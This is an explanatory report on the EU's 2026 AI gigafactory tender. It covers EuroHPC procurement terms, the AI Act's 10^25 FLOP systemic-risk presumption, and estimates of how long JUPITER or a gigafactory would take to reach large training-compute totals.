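# EU AI gigafactories and the oversight of publicly trained systemic-risk models

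## Training compute, the systemic-risk threshold and the European bodies involved

An AI gigafactory, as the European Union uses the term, is a very large data centre for training and running AI models. Private investors would pay for most of it, and the EU and its member states would commit in advance to buying part of its computing time. On 30 July 2026 the EU opened a tender for up to seven such sites, none of which exists yet. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three would have at least 100,000, as the think tank Open Future reported in *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

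Machines of that size could train models big enough to fall into the strictest class of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, models in that class carry systemic risk, meaning that their most advanced abilities could harm public health, safety or society at large, and that the harm could spread through everything people build on them. Public money may therefore soon buy enough computing time to train a model that the EU itself treats as a systemic risk. Someone would have to test that model for dangerous abilities and for how well its safeguards hold. Who would do this, and are they preparing before the machines are built?

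### Training compute, and why laws count it

Training a model means running a large amount of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, a little at a time until its predictions improve. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of the work is arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which computers store as a whole number of fixed length scaled by an exponent, so that 3.14159 becomes 314159 × 10^-5. One such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The AI Act's definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons reprints, also counts assignments of floating-point numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas chip makers advertise speed, measured in FLOP per second. The abbreviations are so similar that even lawyers confuse the two.

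For a language model, a rule of thumb gives the total. Each token that passes forward through the network costs about two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs roughly four more. Hence:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's published figure. One can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they actually reach.

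Legislators like to use training compute as a measure because it can be known early. A model's abilities can't be tested until it is at least partly trained, but the size of a large training run is planned months ahead. The recitals of the AI Act (the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles) rely on this. A provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Because training takes considerable planning, a provider should know before training ends that its model will cross the threshold, as Pinsent Masons explains. This applies especially to facilities that rent out computing time, because an operator that books tens of thousands of chips to one customer for three months can calculate the compute itself.

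Training compute is also a fairly good indicator of a model's ability. Among models built with similar methods at about the same time, those trained with more compute have generally done better on most tests.

But training compute is only an input, and the capability it yields changes as methods improve. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time. A developer's own tests are not the best evidence, but the gap in compute is so wide that, even if the results are somewhat overstated, they show that a model can be strong with comparatively little training compute. A badly run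 project can also use a huge amount of compute and produce a mediocre model. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses for reasoning after its release, which can improve its performance considerably.

### The 10^25 presumption in Article 51

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets out when a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, is classed as posing systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", as assessed with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under paragraph 2, the law presumes high-impact capabilities once the cumulative compute used for training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times that amount, and DeepSeek-V3, on the estimate above,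 used about a third of it.

A provider whose model exceeds the training-compute threshold may contest its classification by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this route. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In doing so, it must weigh the criteria in an annex to the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reprints as *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. The first three criteria listed are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute.

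The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in negotiations in December 2023. Outside estimates at the time put OpenAI's GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25, and very few other models were close to that level. In a set of questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission wrote that the Act "initially" sets this threshold to capture the most advanced models, that a handful of companies then made such models, and that the models covered may change as the state of the art advances.

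Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of training runs, had counted more than thirty models trained with over 10^25 floating-point operations by the middle of 2025. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Paragraph 3 of the article obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require this. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because strong models can then be trained with less compute, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because ordinary models can then exceed it.

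A European model trained at a gigafactory could therefore be a systemic-risk model in law while trailing the best American and Chinese systems by a wide margin. A provider contesting the classification could fairly argue that testing such a model matters less because other models already have the same capabilities, but the duties apply until the Commission accepts that argument.

### The 10^26 figure has no force in the EU

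The threshold of 10^26 operations that often appears in writing about large training runs is American, and is ten times the EU's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. No model was publicly known to have reached 10^26 when Biden signed the order. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

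California kept the figure in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

The AI Act has no second, higher tier at 10^26 FLOP, the threshold used in California. In the EU, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP falls under the same presumption of systemic risk as a model trained with 2 × 10^25, so in a European discussion 10^26 is useful only as a marker of scale. Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

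### Who buys the compute and who supervises the models

The buyer is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a body through which the EU and participating countries pool money to buy and run public supercomputers. It says it has deployed twelve, but that count seems to include Alice Recoque in France, which is due to arrive in 2027 according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The most powerful one in service is JUPITER in Germany, which is fifth in the world in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking.

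EuroHPC has built a network of AI Factories around these machines. Each joins an AI supercomputer to a support service, which EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* page advertises as free to start-ups and small firms. There are 19 in 16 member states, and the EU and the participating countries have committed over €2.6 billion to the network, according to EU Reporter. Axner's *EuroHPC AI Factories* (2026), a set of slides, lists three sites that use supercomputers EuroHPC classes as AI-ready, including JUPITER, one that upgrades an older machine in Spain, and fifteen that are to get new machines. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, told Portuguese journalists in November 2026 that some of the factories were running and others were still under construction, as Diário de Notícias reported in *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*.

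Thirteen smaller offices, the AI Factory Antennas, extend the network to countries without a Factory. Each antenna gives a national AI community secure remote access to a supercomputer elsewhere. ERA Portal Austria (2025) lists seven in member states (Belgium, Cyprus, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and Slovakia) and six in partner countries, including Switzerland, Serbia and the United Kingdom.

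A gigafactory differs from an AI Factory in size, purpose and ownership. The strongest AI Factory has 25,000 high-performance processors, Agence Europe reports, so the smaller gigafactories must eventually have three times as many and the larger ones four times as many. Recital 4 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which gave EuroHPC its new task, describes the most advanced AI Factories as capable of developing "mainly middle-range AI models". Recital 6 ties the bigger sites to "the next generation of frontier AI models", and the legal definition of a gigafactory requires enough capacity for the whole life of very large models, from development to large-scale use.

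The change in ownership may matter most for testing. EuroHPC will own the new Austrian machine, for example, under the terms of EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of "AI:AT"* (2026), so it can decide what runs there and on what conditions. A gigafactory will belong to an industry-led consortium. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes public bodies as an "anchor customer" whose purchases of computing time make it easier for the consortium to raise private money. Their rights as customers will depend on the contract and the general law.

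The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, wherever their providers trained them. This includes classifying models with systemic risk under Article 51. The AI Office does not run EuroHPC or buy the computing time, but the Commission as a whole is involved in both supervising the models and governing EuroHPC, because it also represents the EU on EuroHPC's governing board.

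### From InvestAI to the tender

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen first announced the gigafactories in a speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. They were part of InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI across Europe, including €20 billion for gigafactories. The Commission presented them at the time as places to train the most complex, very large models. On 9 April 2025, it made infrastructure for training advanced models a core pillar of the AI Continent Action Plan, its wider strategy for European AI.

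Interest was strong at first. ITPro reported in *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* that an informal call drew 77 proposals, when Virkkunen had expected four or five. But EuroHPC's founding regulation did not give it adequate means to support such sites, and the governments provided the legal basis only in January 2026, in the regulation that contains the recitals above.

Planned public funding has since fallen from €20 billion to about half that, from EU funds and national budgets combined, according to *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* in the Czech business daily e15. The Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion of the EU's own share is firm, according to Open Future, and the rest depends on a long-term budget that the member states have yet to agree on.

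Officials have also broadened their description of the project. In its tender announcement, EuroHPC still promises frontier training, but alongside fine-tuning and inference (running finished models), and it singles out start-ups and small firms as users. A site with 75,000 chips might run only thousands of modest jobs and never host a training run near 10^25 FLOP, or it might give one developer a large block of time. The risk at issue here arises only in the second case.

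On 25 November 2026, EuroHPC moved the deadline for bids to build the larger gigafactories to 30 December, the third deadline it has set for them, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets a deadline of 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones, so that governments can finish their budget procedures. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the Commission still expects to choose the winners early in 2027 and expects construction to start that year.

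## The gigafactory tender of July 2026

When the Commission closed its informal call for gigafactory proposals in June 2025, it had received 76 expressions of interest, for 60 sites in 16 member states. Virkkunen gave the number as 77. According to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025), the respondents included data-centre operators, telecoms companies, power suppliers and investors, and together expected to buy at least three million AI chips. The expressions of interest did not commit anyone to build or pay for anything.

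The Commission planned to open a formal competition in the last quarter of 2025, but it had to wait for an amendment to EuroHPC's regulation. The EU's governments approved the amendment on 9 December 2025 (Agence Europe, *EU Council gives go-ahead for first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’*), and it took effect on 20 January 2026 (European Commission, *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities*, 2026). The governments also changed the Commission's draft procurement rules. According to a note by the Council of the European Union, EuroHPC and the interested states now sign a joint procurement agreement and then buy computing time together, much as they already do for the AI Factories.

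Each state that wanted a gigafactory had to promise its share of the funding before the competition could open. In a Q&A from before the tender, EuroHPC JU explained that the promise lapses if no site wins in that state, though the state may still buy computing time at a site elsewhere. It also said that governments take no part in the evaluation, which independent experts and an accredited financial institution carry out. Governments are excluded because EU law restricts state aid, and a payment counts as state aid only if a government is responsible for the decision to make it.

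At that stage, EuroHPC still hoped to open the competition in February 2026. The competition opened on 30 July, by which time 18 member states had signed the agreement.

### Two lots, each in two phases

The tender offers support for seven sites, up from the five described in The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* before the call opened. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide them into medium-scale sites (Lot 1) and large-scale sites (Lot 2). Every site would open at a reduced size and expand if more public money arrives. The list of countries below comes from Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

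| | Lot 1 (medium-scale) | Lot 2 (large-scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size in phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money per project, phase 1 | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, phase 2 | up to a further €400 million | up to a further €800 million |
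| EU money for the whole lot | up to €2 billion | up to €3 billion |
| Power for computing equipment, phase 2 | at least 120 megawatts | at least 150 megawatts |
| Prospective host countries | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing performance equal to that of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. EuroHPC uses the H100 only as a yardstick and wants gigafactories to install the newest chips available. If a newer chip did the work of four H100s, for example, a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only 25,000 of the newer chips. EuroHPC puts JUPITER, a machine that Europe already has, at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. A Lot 1 gigafactory in its first phase could therefore be about as powerful as JUPITER, and a Lot 2 gigafactory less than twice as powerful.

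These sizes are minimums. A consortium may build larger, but it gets no extra EU money for it. It may also spread a project over several places, in one country or more, as long as one site reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents. The Spanish bid, for instance, is split between Móra la Nova in Catalonia and San Fernando de Henares near Madrid, according to the news site Infobae. A Lot 2 project can meet its target of 100,000 H100-equivalents by combining sites hundreds of kilometres apart. That is a drawback for a single very large training run, because the chips exchange data constantly and work best on one fast local network.

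Ten countries are competing to host seven projects, and eight others have signed up only as contributors. Five of the ten are competing for three places in Lot 2, though ECO reports that Portugal has been negotiating with Spain over a joint Iberian bid. Portugal's government has declared its bid to be of strategic national interest, which secures a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes if the bid wins.

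### How the purchase works

The amended regulation lets the EU support a gigafactory in two ways. It can pay a grant towards the computing equipment while the consortium is building, or it can agree in advance to buy computing time once the site is running. EuroHPC originally meant to let each consortium choose, but the tender allows only the advance purchase.

The choice between a grant and an advance purchase matters mainly to whoever has to raise the money. With a grant, the public would pay early and share the risk that the site never opens. An advance purchase leaves the consortium to pay for everything up front, while the public pays later for a service. In return, the consortium is already certain of part of its income for the first five years.

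Each consortium first states what it will charge per hour for each type of chip, at two levels of service. One is a managed platform where developers train and adapt their own models, with direct access to the hardware for expert users. The other provides ready-made models and tools, including tools for checking compliance with the AI Act. EuroHPC then ranks the bids by score and offers contracts from the highest down until the budget runs out.

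A winning consortium signs two contracts with EuroHPC at the same time. A framework contract sets the general terms for up to six and a half years, and a first specific contract orders computing time for phase 1. The consortium then has at most 18 months to build and equip the site, pass a technical audit and start service. The date service starts is called operational readiness, or T0. The EU and the participating states start paying only then, in instalments over five years. In exchange, they receive public access time, the share of the site's computing time that they bought in advance. The contract fixes the amount they pay, so the number of hours depends on the prices in the winning bid.

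The EU pays at most the sum in the table or 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, whichever is lower. In phase 1 of Lot 1, the sum is €100 million, which is 17% of about €590 million, so a consortium that spends less than €590 million on equipment gets less than the full amount. The states must at least match the EU's payment, which brings the public share of equipment spending to 34% when both pay the maximum percentage.

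For the large sites, the 17% limit may be tighter than the €1 billion limit. A consortium would have to spend roughly €5.9 billion on computing equipment to receive the full €1 billion for a Lot 2 project over both phases. EuroHPC estimates the cost of an entire gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more. Even if all of a €5 billion project went on computing equipment, the EU could contribute no more than €850 million.

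Bidders have complained that the 34% figure overstates the public contribution. In late November 2026, Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, drawing on interviews by the news outlet Reporter, cited industry experts who objected that the public money covers only the AI chips and not buildings, network connections, software, staff or electricity. They are right about buildings, staff and electricity but seem to overstate the rest, because EuroHPC JU's earlier questions and answers included processors, storage, fast networking, rack cooling and software in the equipment costs. Buildings and electricity are still large expenses, and the public share of a gigafactory's total cost will be well below a third.

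The same experts objected to a rule that, as they understood it, divides computing time equally between training models and running them, when demand is closer to 30% training and 70% running. The objection looks mistaken, because the equal split in Lot 1 is between two levels of service, a managed platform and ready-made services, and the platform can also run finished models. The split applies only to public access time, and EuroHPC can depart from it by up to 10% in the first contract and change it freely in later ones. In Lot 2 the split starts at 60% for the platform and 40% for ready-made services.

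Public jobs normally share the machine with those of commercial customers. If a public buyer needs to run an exceptionally heavy job, such as training a large foundation model (EuroHPC's own example), the specifications require the consortium to make its best efforts to provide the computing power as a single undivided block, with priority. The two sides must also agree on the timing, so a public buyer can't demand the whole machine. But EuroHPC has allowed for the possibility that public access time will go to one big model.

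### Who pays for the rest

The consortium finances everything else. The Spanish bid is less private than the official description suggests. According to Infobae, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS and Telefónica would each own 15.67% of the company, and the software firm Multiverse Computing 4%, which gives private shareholders 51%. The Spanish government would hold 47.99% through a state technology fund, and has authorised an investment of €719 million for this. Catalonia would hold the remaining 1%. Spain has separately set aside €300 million for EuroHPC to spend on services. The state would therefore be both the gigafactory's largest single shareholder and one of its customers.

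Companies elsewhere have been more cautious. The Next Web reported that Schwarz Group, the German owner of Lidl, had become somewhat less enthusiastic because the procedure was long and complex, and was building its own data centre south of Berlin without waiting for subsidies. Tim Höttges, the chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, said his company would take part only if industry and government customers guaranteed the demand. The public purchase guarantees part of that demand, but most of the machine's capacity would still need paying customers.

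### Phase 2 depends on the next EU budget

The EU plans its spending in seven-year budgets. The current one, which ends in 2027, provides a firm €1 billion to cover phase 1 of all seven sites. The other €4 billion would come from the 2028–2034 budget, and EuroHPC cannot award any of it before the end of 2027. That money also depends on the EU adopting the budget and the spending programmes under it, setting up a successor to EuroHPC, and formally deciding to release the funds.

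The consortium must nevertheless submit a binding plan for the full-size site when it bids. If the money comes, the consortium has up to 12 months to install the remaining chips. If the money doesn't come, the contract commits the EU to nothing beyond phase 1. The consortium could still expand at its own expense, and a company with enough commercial customers might do that.

Seven sites add up to 220,000 H100-equivalents at their minimum phase 1 sizes and 600,000 at their full sizes, so firm public funding covers a little over a third of the planned capacity. The bidders who spoke to Reporter named the uncertainty over phase 2 funding as their second worry, after demand. The concern is reasonable, because a lender judging a phase 2 plan in early 2027 will have to do so before the public money for it has been budgeted.

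For model testing, this means Europe may have several sites of JUPITER's size or somewhat larger for a year or more before any has 75,000 chips, if any ever does. The sites may also open at different times, since each consortium sets its own opening date within the 18 months.

### Who controls a site

EuroHPC's control rules cover the coordinator and the hosting entity. Every bid must name a coordinator, which leads the consortium and must have real decision-making powers. It must be a legal entity incorporated in the EU and controlled by European entities or citizens. EuroHPC defines control broadly, so a majority of European shareholders is not enough if a foreign company has a veto, dominates the board or controls the coordinator through commercial or financial ties. The hosting entity, which operates the site, must have its legal seat in a member state. Staff of the hosting entity or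 the coordinator must run critical services, such as system administration and disaster recovery, from inside the EU.

Other companies in the consortium may come from countries that belong to the OECD, have signed certain technology agreements with the EU, or take part in EuroHPC or in two EU funding programmes. Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and India among these countries. An American company can therefore own part of a gigafactory, as long as it doesn't control the coordinator.

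A public governance body of Commission and state representatives oversees the consortium. The consortium needs its approval for any substantial change to the gigafactory's ownership, finances or legal form, and for a significant change of purpose. Access for customers from outside the EU also needs the body's approval if their use of the site could raise concerns about the Union's security, interests or autonomy. The body will regularly review what types of user the site serves and how the consortium screens them, but here it can only suggest further measures.

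These powers cover who owns the machine and who has access to it. Whether they could also cover the testing of a model trained on it depends on the wording of the regulation and the model contract.

### American cloud companies as customers

A gigafactory is open to customers worldwide. Besides the public bodies, each one may have large private anchor customers, and EuroHPC expressly allows these to include hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Hyperscalers rent computing power in bulk and resell it to their own customers.

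The sharpest criticism of the tender concerns a provision that lets a hyperscaler renting part of a gigafactory run its services there independently. Those services need not meet the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the site, such as keeping all data in the EU and under the law of a member state. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the think tank Open Future, argues that the customers with enough demand to make such a site profitable will probably include the companies whose hold on Europe's cloud market the sovereignty agenda is supposed to loosen. It cites the Commission's impact assessment for the Cloud and AI Development Act, which found that operators of new data centres often lease their space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts bring a faster return.

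EuroHPC anticipated the objection. A consortium that starts with a few large customers must explain how it will manage the risk of depending on them and present a strategy, with deadlines, for widening its customer base within Europe. The specifications also require the consortium to screen users across the whole site, including the final users of any capacity that a hyperscaler resells. Open Future acknowledges the rule on customer concentration but still sees a tension.

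The screening rule is the stronger of EuroHPC's two answers because it applies to everyone from the first day. The strategy for finding European customers is weaker because the consortium writes it and it only works if those customers sign up. There is some sign of demand. The Czech bidder České Radiokomunikace has signed agreements with Multiverse Computing and the German firm Polarise, which together want tens of megawatts of its planned capacity, according to the Czech technology site Lupa.cz. That is a significant amount compared with the 120-megawatt minimum for a full-size Lot 1 site, although an agreement signed before the site exists is easier to leave than a lease.

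The other part of the sovereignty criticism is that the chips will be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). The German broadcaster DW reports that AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm have signed letters of intent to supply the consortia. EuroHPC expects each gigafactory to run on European-controlled software within four years of opening but only encourages European chips, because no European company currently makes chips equivalent to the American ones. *The AI Gigafactory*, an essay on a discussion among experts, warns that the sites could rely entirely on foreign suppliers.

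Much of this dispute is about what sovereignty means. Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reported that the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier, replying to critics, described the aim as "sovereign compute", meaning that European law fully protects the data and no third country can interfere with it. On that definition, Nvidia chips in a European-run building are acceptable, and the main problem is a hyperscaler's exempted part of the building. The chips matter more to anyone worried that Washington could cut off supplies. The tender does a fair amount to address the concern about data but little to address the one about chip supply.

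Open Future's other objection would apply even if every customer were European. It argues that a facility of this size makes sense only if Europe will need a great deal of concentrated computing power, and that building it in advance pushes European AI in that direction. The experts in *The AI Gigafactory* saw no convincing business case and described industrial demand as anaemic. Bidders told Reporter that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. If they are right, the sites will probably sell most of their computing time for running models, or sell it in large blocks to a few big customers. One of those big customers could train a model large enough to count as a systemic risk, and that customer might well be a company from outside Europe.

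### Postponements

The tender documents set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for both lots. On 22 October Infobae carried a report by the Spanish news agency Europa Press that the Commission had extended it to 3 December. According to the agency's sources, no consortium in any country had submitted a bid. Companies competing for contracts of this size tend to file late, so a lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is not unusual. But extending the deadline for everyone suggests that the organisers did not expect enough complete bids by the original date.

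On 5 November, EuroHPC JU kept the Lot 2 deadline at 3 December but moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 because of the national budget procedures. It also told consortia in both lots to create their bids again in the submission system because, for technical reasons, it would disregard everything already there, including drafts.

Four days later, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the delay was "very regrettable", ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* reported. She said that projects worth billions require several countries and companies to work together, and that the member states themselves had asked for more time to organise their financing and contracts. She hoped that EuroHPC would assess the bids "very, very quickly" and that the projects could start within a year. Her account fits EuroHPC's stated reason for moving Lot 1, and implies that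 the governments that had signed up in July to pay for the sites were still not ready to do so in November.

On 25 November the bid deadline for Lot 2 moved again, to 30 December. According to El Derecho, the extension this time was meant to give bidders more time to prepare. Spain's consortium is bidding in that lot, and Spain held a general election on 29 November. By the end of November EuroHPC had not selected any sites.

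The delays have been hardest on bidders that were nearly ready. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the gigafactory bid at České Radiokomunikace, told Lupa.cz that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional, and that a strategic project needs predictability and clear rules. His company can wait because, as e15 reports, it is already building a data centre at Zbraslav, on the edge of Prague, and will operate it whether or not it wins. A consortium that needs the public contract before it can borrow does not have that fallback.

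The repeated extensions have left EuroHPC with a tight schedule. The firm €1 billion belongs to the EU budget that ends on 31 December 2027, and the last bids are now due on 4 February 2027, which leaves just under eleven months to evaluate the bids, make the awards and sign the contracts. If EuroHPC signs in mid-2027, the 18-month limit means the first sites must open by the end of 2028, with phase 1 chips only. An expansion to 75,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents would then probably follow in 2029 or later, depending on when the EU releases the money from its next budget.

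## How large a model JUPITER or a gigafactory could train

The training compute that JUPITER or a gigafactory could deliver is the product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation here means the share of peak speed that the chips reach during real training.

### Days needed for 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Developers usually train in 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than 32-bit ones but much faster to process. The listed speed assumes that many of the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip. Ordinary training can't use that shortcut, so the usable peak is half as high, about 990 trillion operations (9.9 × 10^14 FLOP) per second.

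Two well-documented runs suggest a utilisation of about 35%. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B reports 30.84 million H100-hours, which would have yielded 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at peak speed. Training the model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 35% of that. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million hours for the main training of DeepSeek-V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 made for export to China with the same arithmetic speed. The estimated 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for that model is also about 35% of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, so the two percentages match partly by chance.

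A less experienced team on a new machine might reach only 25% of the chips' rated peak performance. An excellent one might reach 45%, slightly more than the 38% to 43% that Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) for periods when its run was going smoothly. EuroHPC JU asks bidders to report chip utilisation during training and sets a target above 85%, but this almost certainly measures the share of time the chips are busy. A chip can count as busy all the time and still do only a third of the arithmetic it is rated for, because it spends much of that time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

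For a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents at 35%, the calculation runs as follows:

100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second

3.5 × 10^19 × 86,400 seconds = 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP per day

10^26 ÷ (3.0 × 10^24) = 33 days

| Machine | 10^25 FLOP at 35% | 10^26 FLOP at 25% | 10^26 FLOP at 35% | 10^26 FLOP at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER (24,000) | 14 days | 195 days | 139 days | 108 days |
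| Lot 1, phase 1 (25,000) | 13 days | 187 days | 134 days | 104 days |
| Lot 2, phase 1 (40,000) | 8 days | 117 days | 84 days | 65 days |
| Lot 1, phase 2 (75,000) | 4 days | 62 days | 45 days | 35 days |
| Lot 2, phase 2 (100,000) | 3 days | 47 days | 33 days | 26 days |

All of these times assume that one customer has every chip, but JUPITER, which Europe already owns, could physically reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A full-size Lot 2 gigafactory would shorten a run of 10^26 FLOP from four and a half months on JUPITER to about one month. Some sites may be larger than the minimum, since EuroHPC awards extra points for size up to 100,000 H100-equivalents in Lot 1 and 200,000 in Lot 2. With 200,000, the same run would take about 17 days.

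A developer who kept the ratio of training data to parameters in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could use 10^26 FLOP to train a model of about 660 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories* (2025), a set of draft slides from when the gigafactories were first presented to its governing board, describes models with "tens of trillions of parameters". Models that large are realistic only if they use a small share of their parameters for each token. A model with ten trillion parameters, all of them active for every token, would need about 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train on as much text as Llama, which would occupy a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents for ten months. If it used only about 5.5% of its parameters for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, it would need about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 17 days at the same site.

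### What the tender counts as an H100

The table treats each H100-equivalent as a real H100. This is nearly true for JUPITER, whose chips are from the same generation as the H100 and have about the same 16-bit speed. Gigafactories will use newer chips, which EuroHPC converts to H100-equivalents with its own formula, set out in Annex 6 of the tender specifications.

The formula gives a chip a score for each number format from 32 bits down to 4. Each score combines the chip's arithmetic speed (C) with the speed of its memory (BW):

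score = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (I × BW ÷ 0.001) + 1 ÷ C)

I is fixed for each format and doubles each time the format halves in length, since shorter numbers take less time to fetch. The overall score is an average weighted 5% for 32-bit formats, 35% for 16-bit, 37.5% for 8-bit and 22.5% for 4-bit. Dividing that average by the H100's gives the number of H100-equivalents. Under the annex, vendors are asked for sustained speeds, but Nvidia's peak figures for the H100 give a result within 0.2% of EuroHPC's baseline.

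The H100 can't do 4-bit arithmetic, so it scores zero on more than a fifth of the index, while newer chips score very highly on that part. Short formats are especially useful for running finished models, which gigafactories will do a lot. But the index overstates the advantage of new chips for 16-bit training. The table below compares EuroHPC's scores with the 16-bit speeds in Nvidia's specifications, for a site that just reaches 100,000 H100-equivalents.

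| Chip | EuroHPC's score | 16-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Chips needed | 10^26 FLOP at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 100,000 | 33 days |
| GB200 NVL72 | 3.44 | 2.5 | 29,000 | 46 days |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 7.26 | 4.0 | 13,800 | 60 days |

A Lot 1 gigafactory could meet its phase 1 minimum with only about 3,400 Vera Rubin chips. It would then have less than 60% of JUPITER's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take eight months.

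Two other factors could make training faster. Developers are moving to shorter number formats for training too, as DeepSeek did, and a Rubin chip is nearly nine times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so EuroHPC's index would understate its speed for such training. Sites may also be larger than the minimum, because a Lot 2 site must eventually support 150 megawatts of computing equipment. A rack of 72 GB200 chips draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so a site could power up to 90,000 chips, or about 300,000 equivalents on the index. It could then finish a 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days. Few consortia are likely to build on that scale, because the chips alone would cost several billion euros and EuroHPC lets a bidder justify a lower power capacity. On balance, the times in the first table are reasonable for sites somewhat above the minimum size and optimistic for those that only just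 meet it.

### How JUPITER's time is shared out

EuroHPC paid half of JUPITER's cost, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid the rest. EuroHPC allocates its share of the computing time through Europe-wide calls, and the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, an alliance of Germany's three national computing centres, allocates the German share. Researchers apply for a number of hours, reviewers judge the proposals, and successful projects use their hours over several months or a year alongside many others. AI developers compete for this time with climate scientists, physicists and biologists.

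No one can give a single user all of JUPITER for months, because its two owners divide the computing time and each has a long queue of users. Operators of such machines also usually limit a job to about a day, after which it saves its progress and rejoins the queue. A user may get every chip for a few hours to set a record or test a program, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would keep everyone else off the machine for four and a half months.

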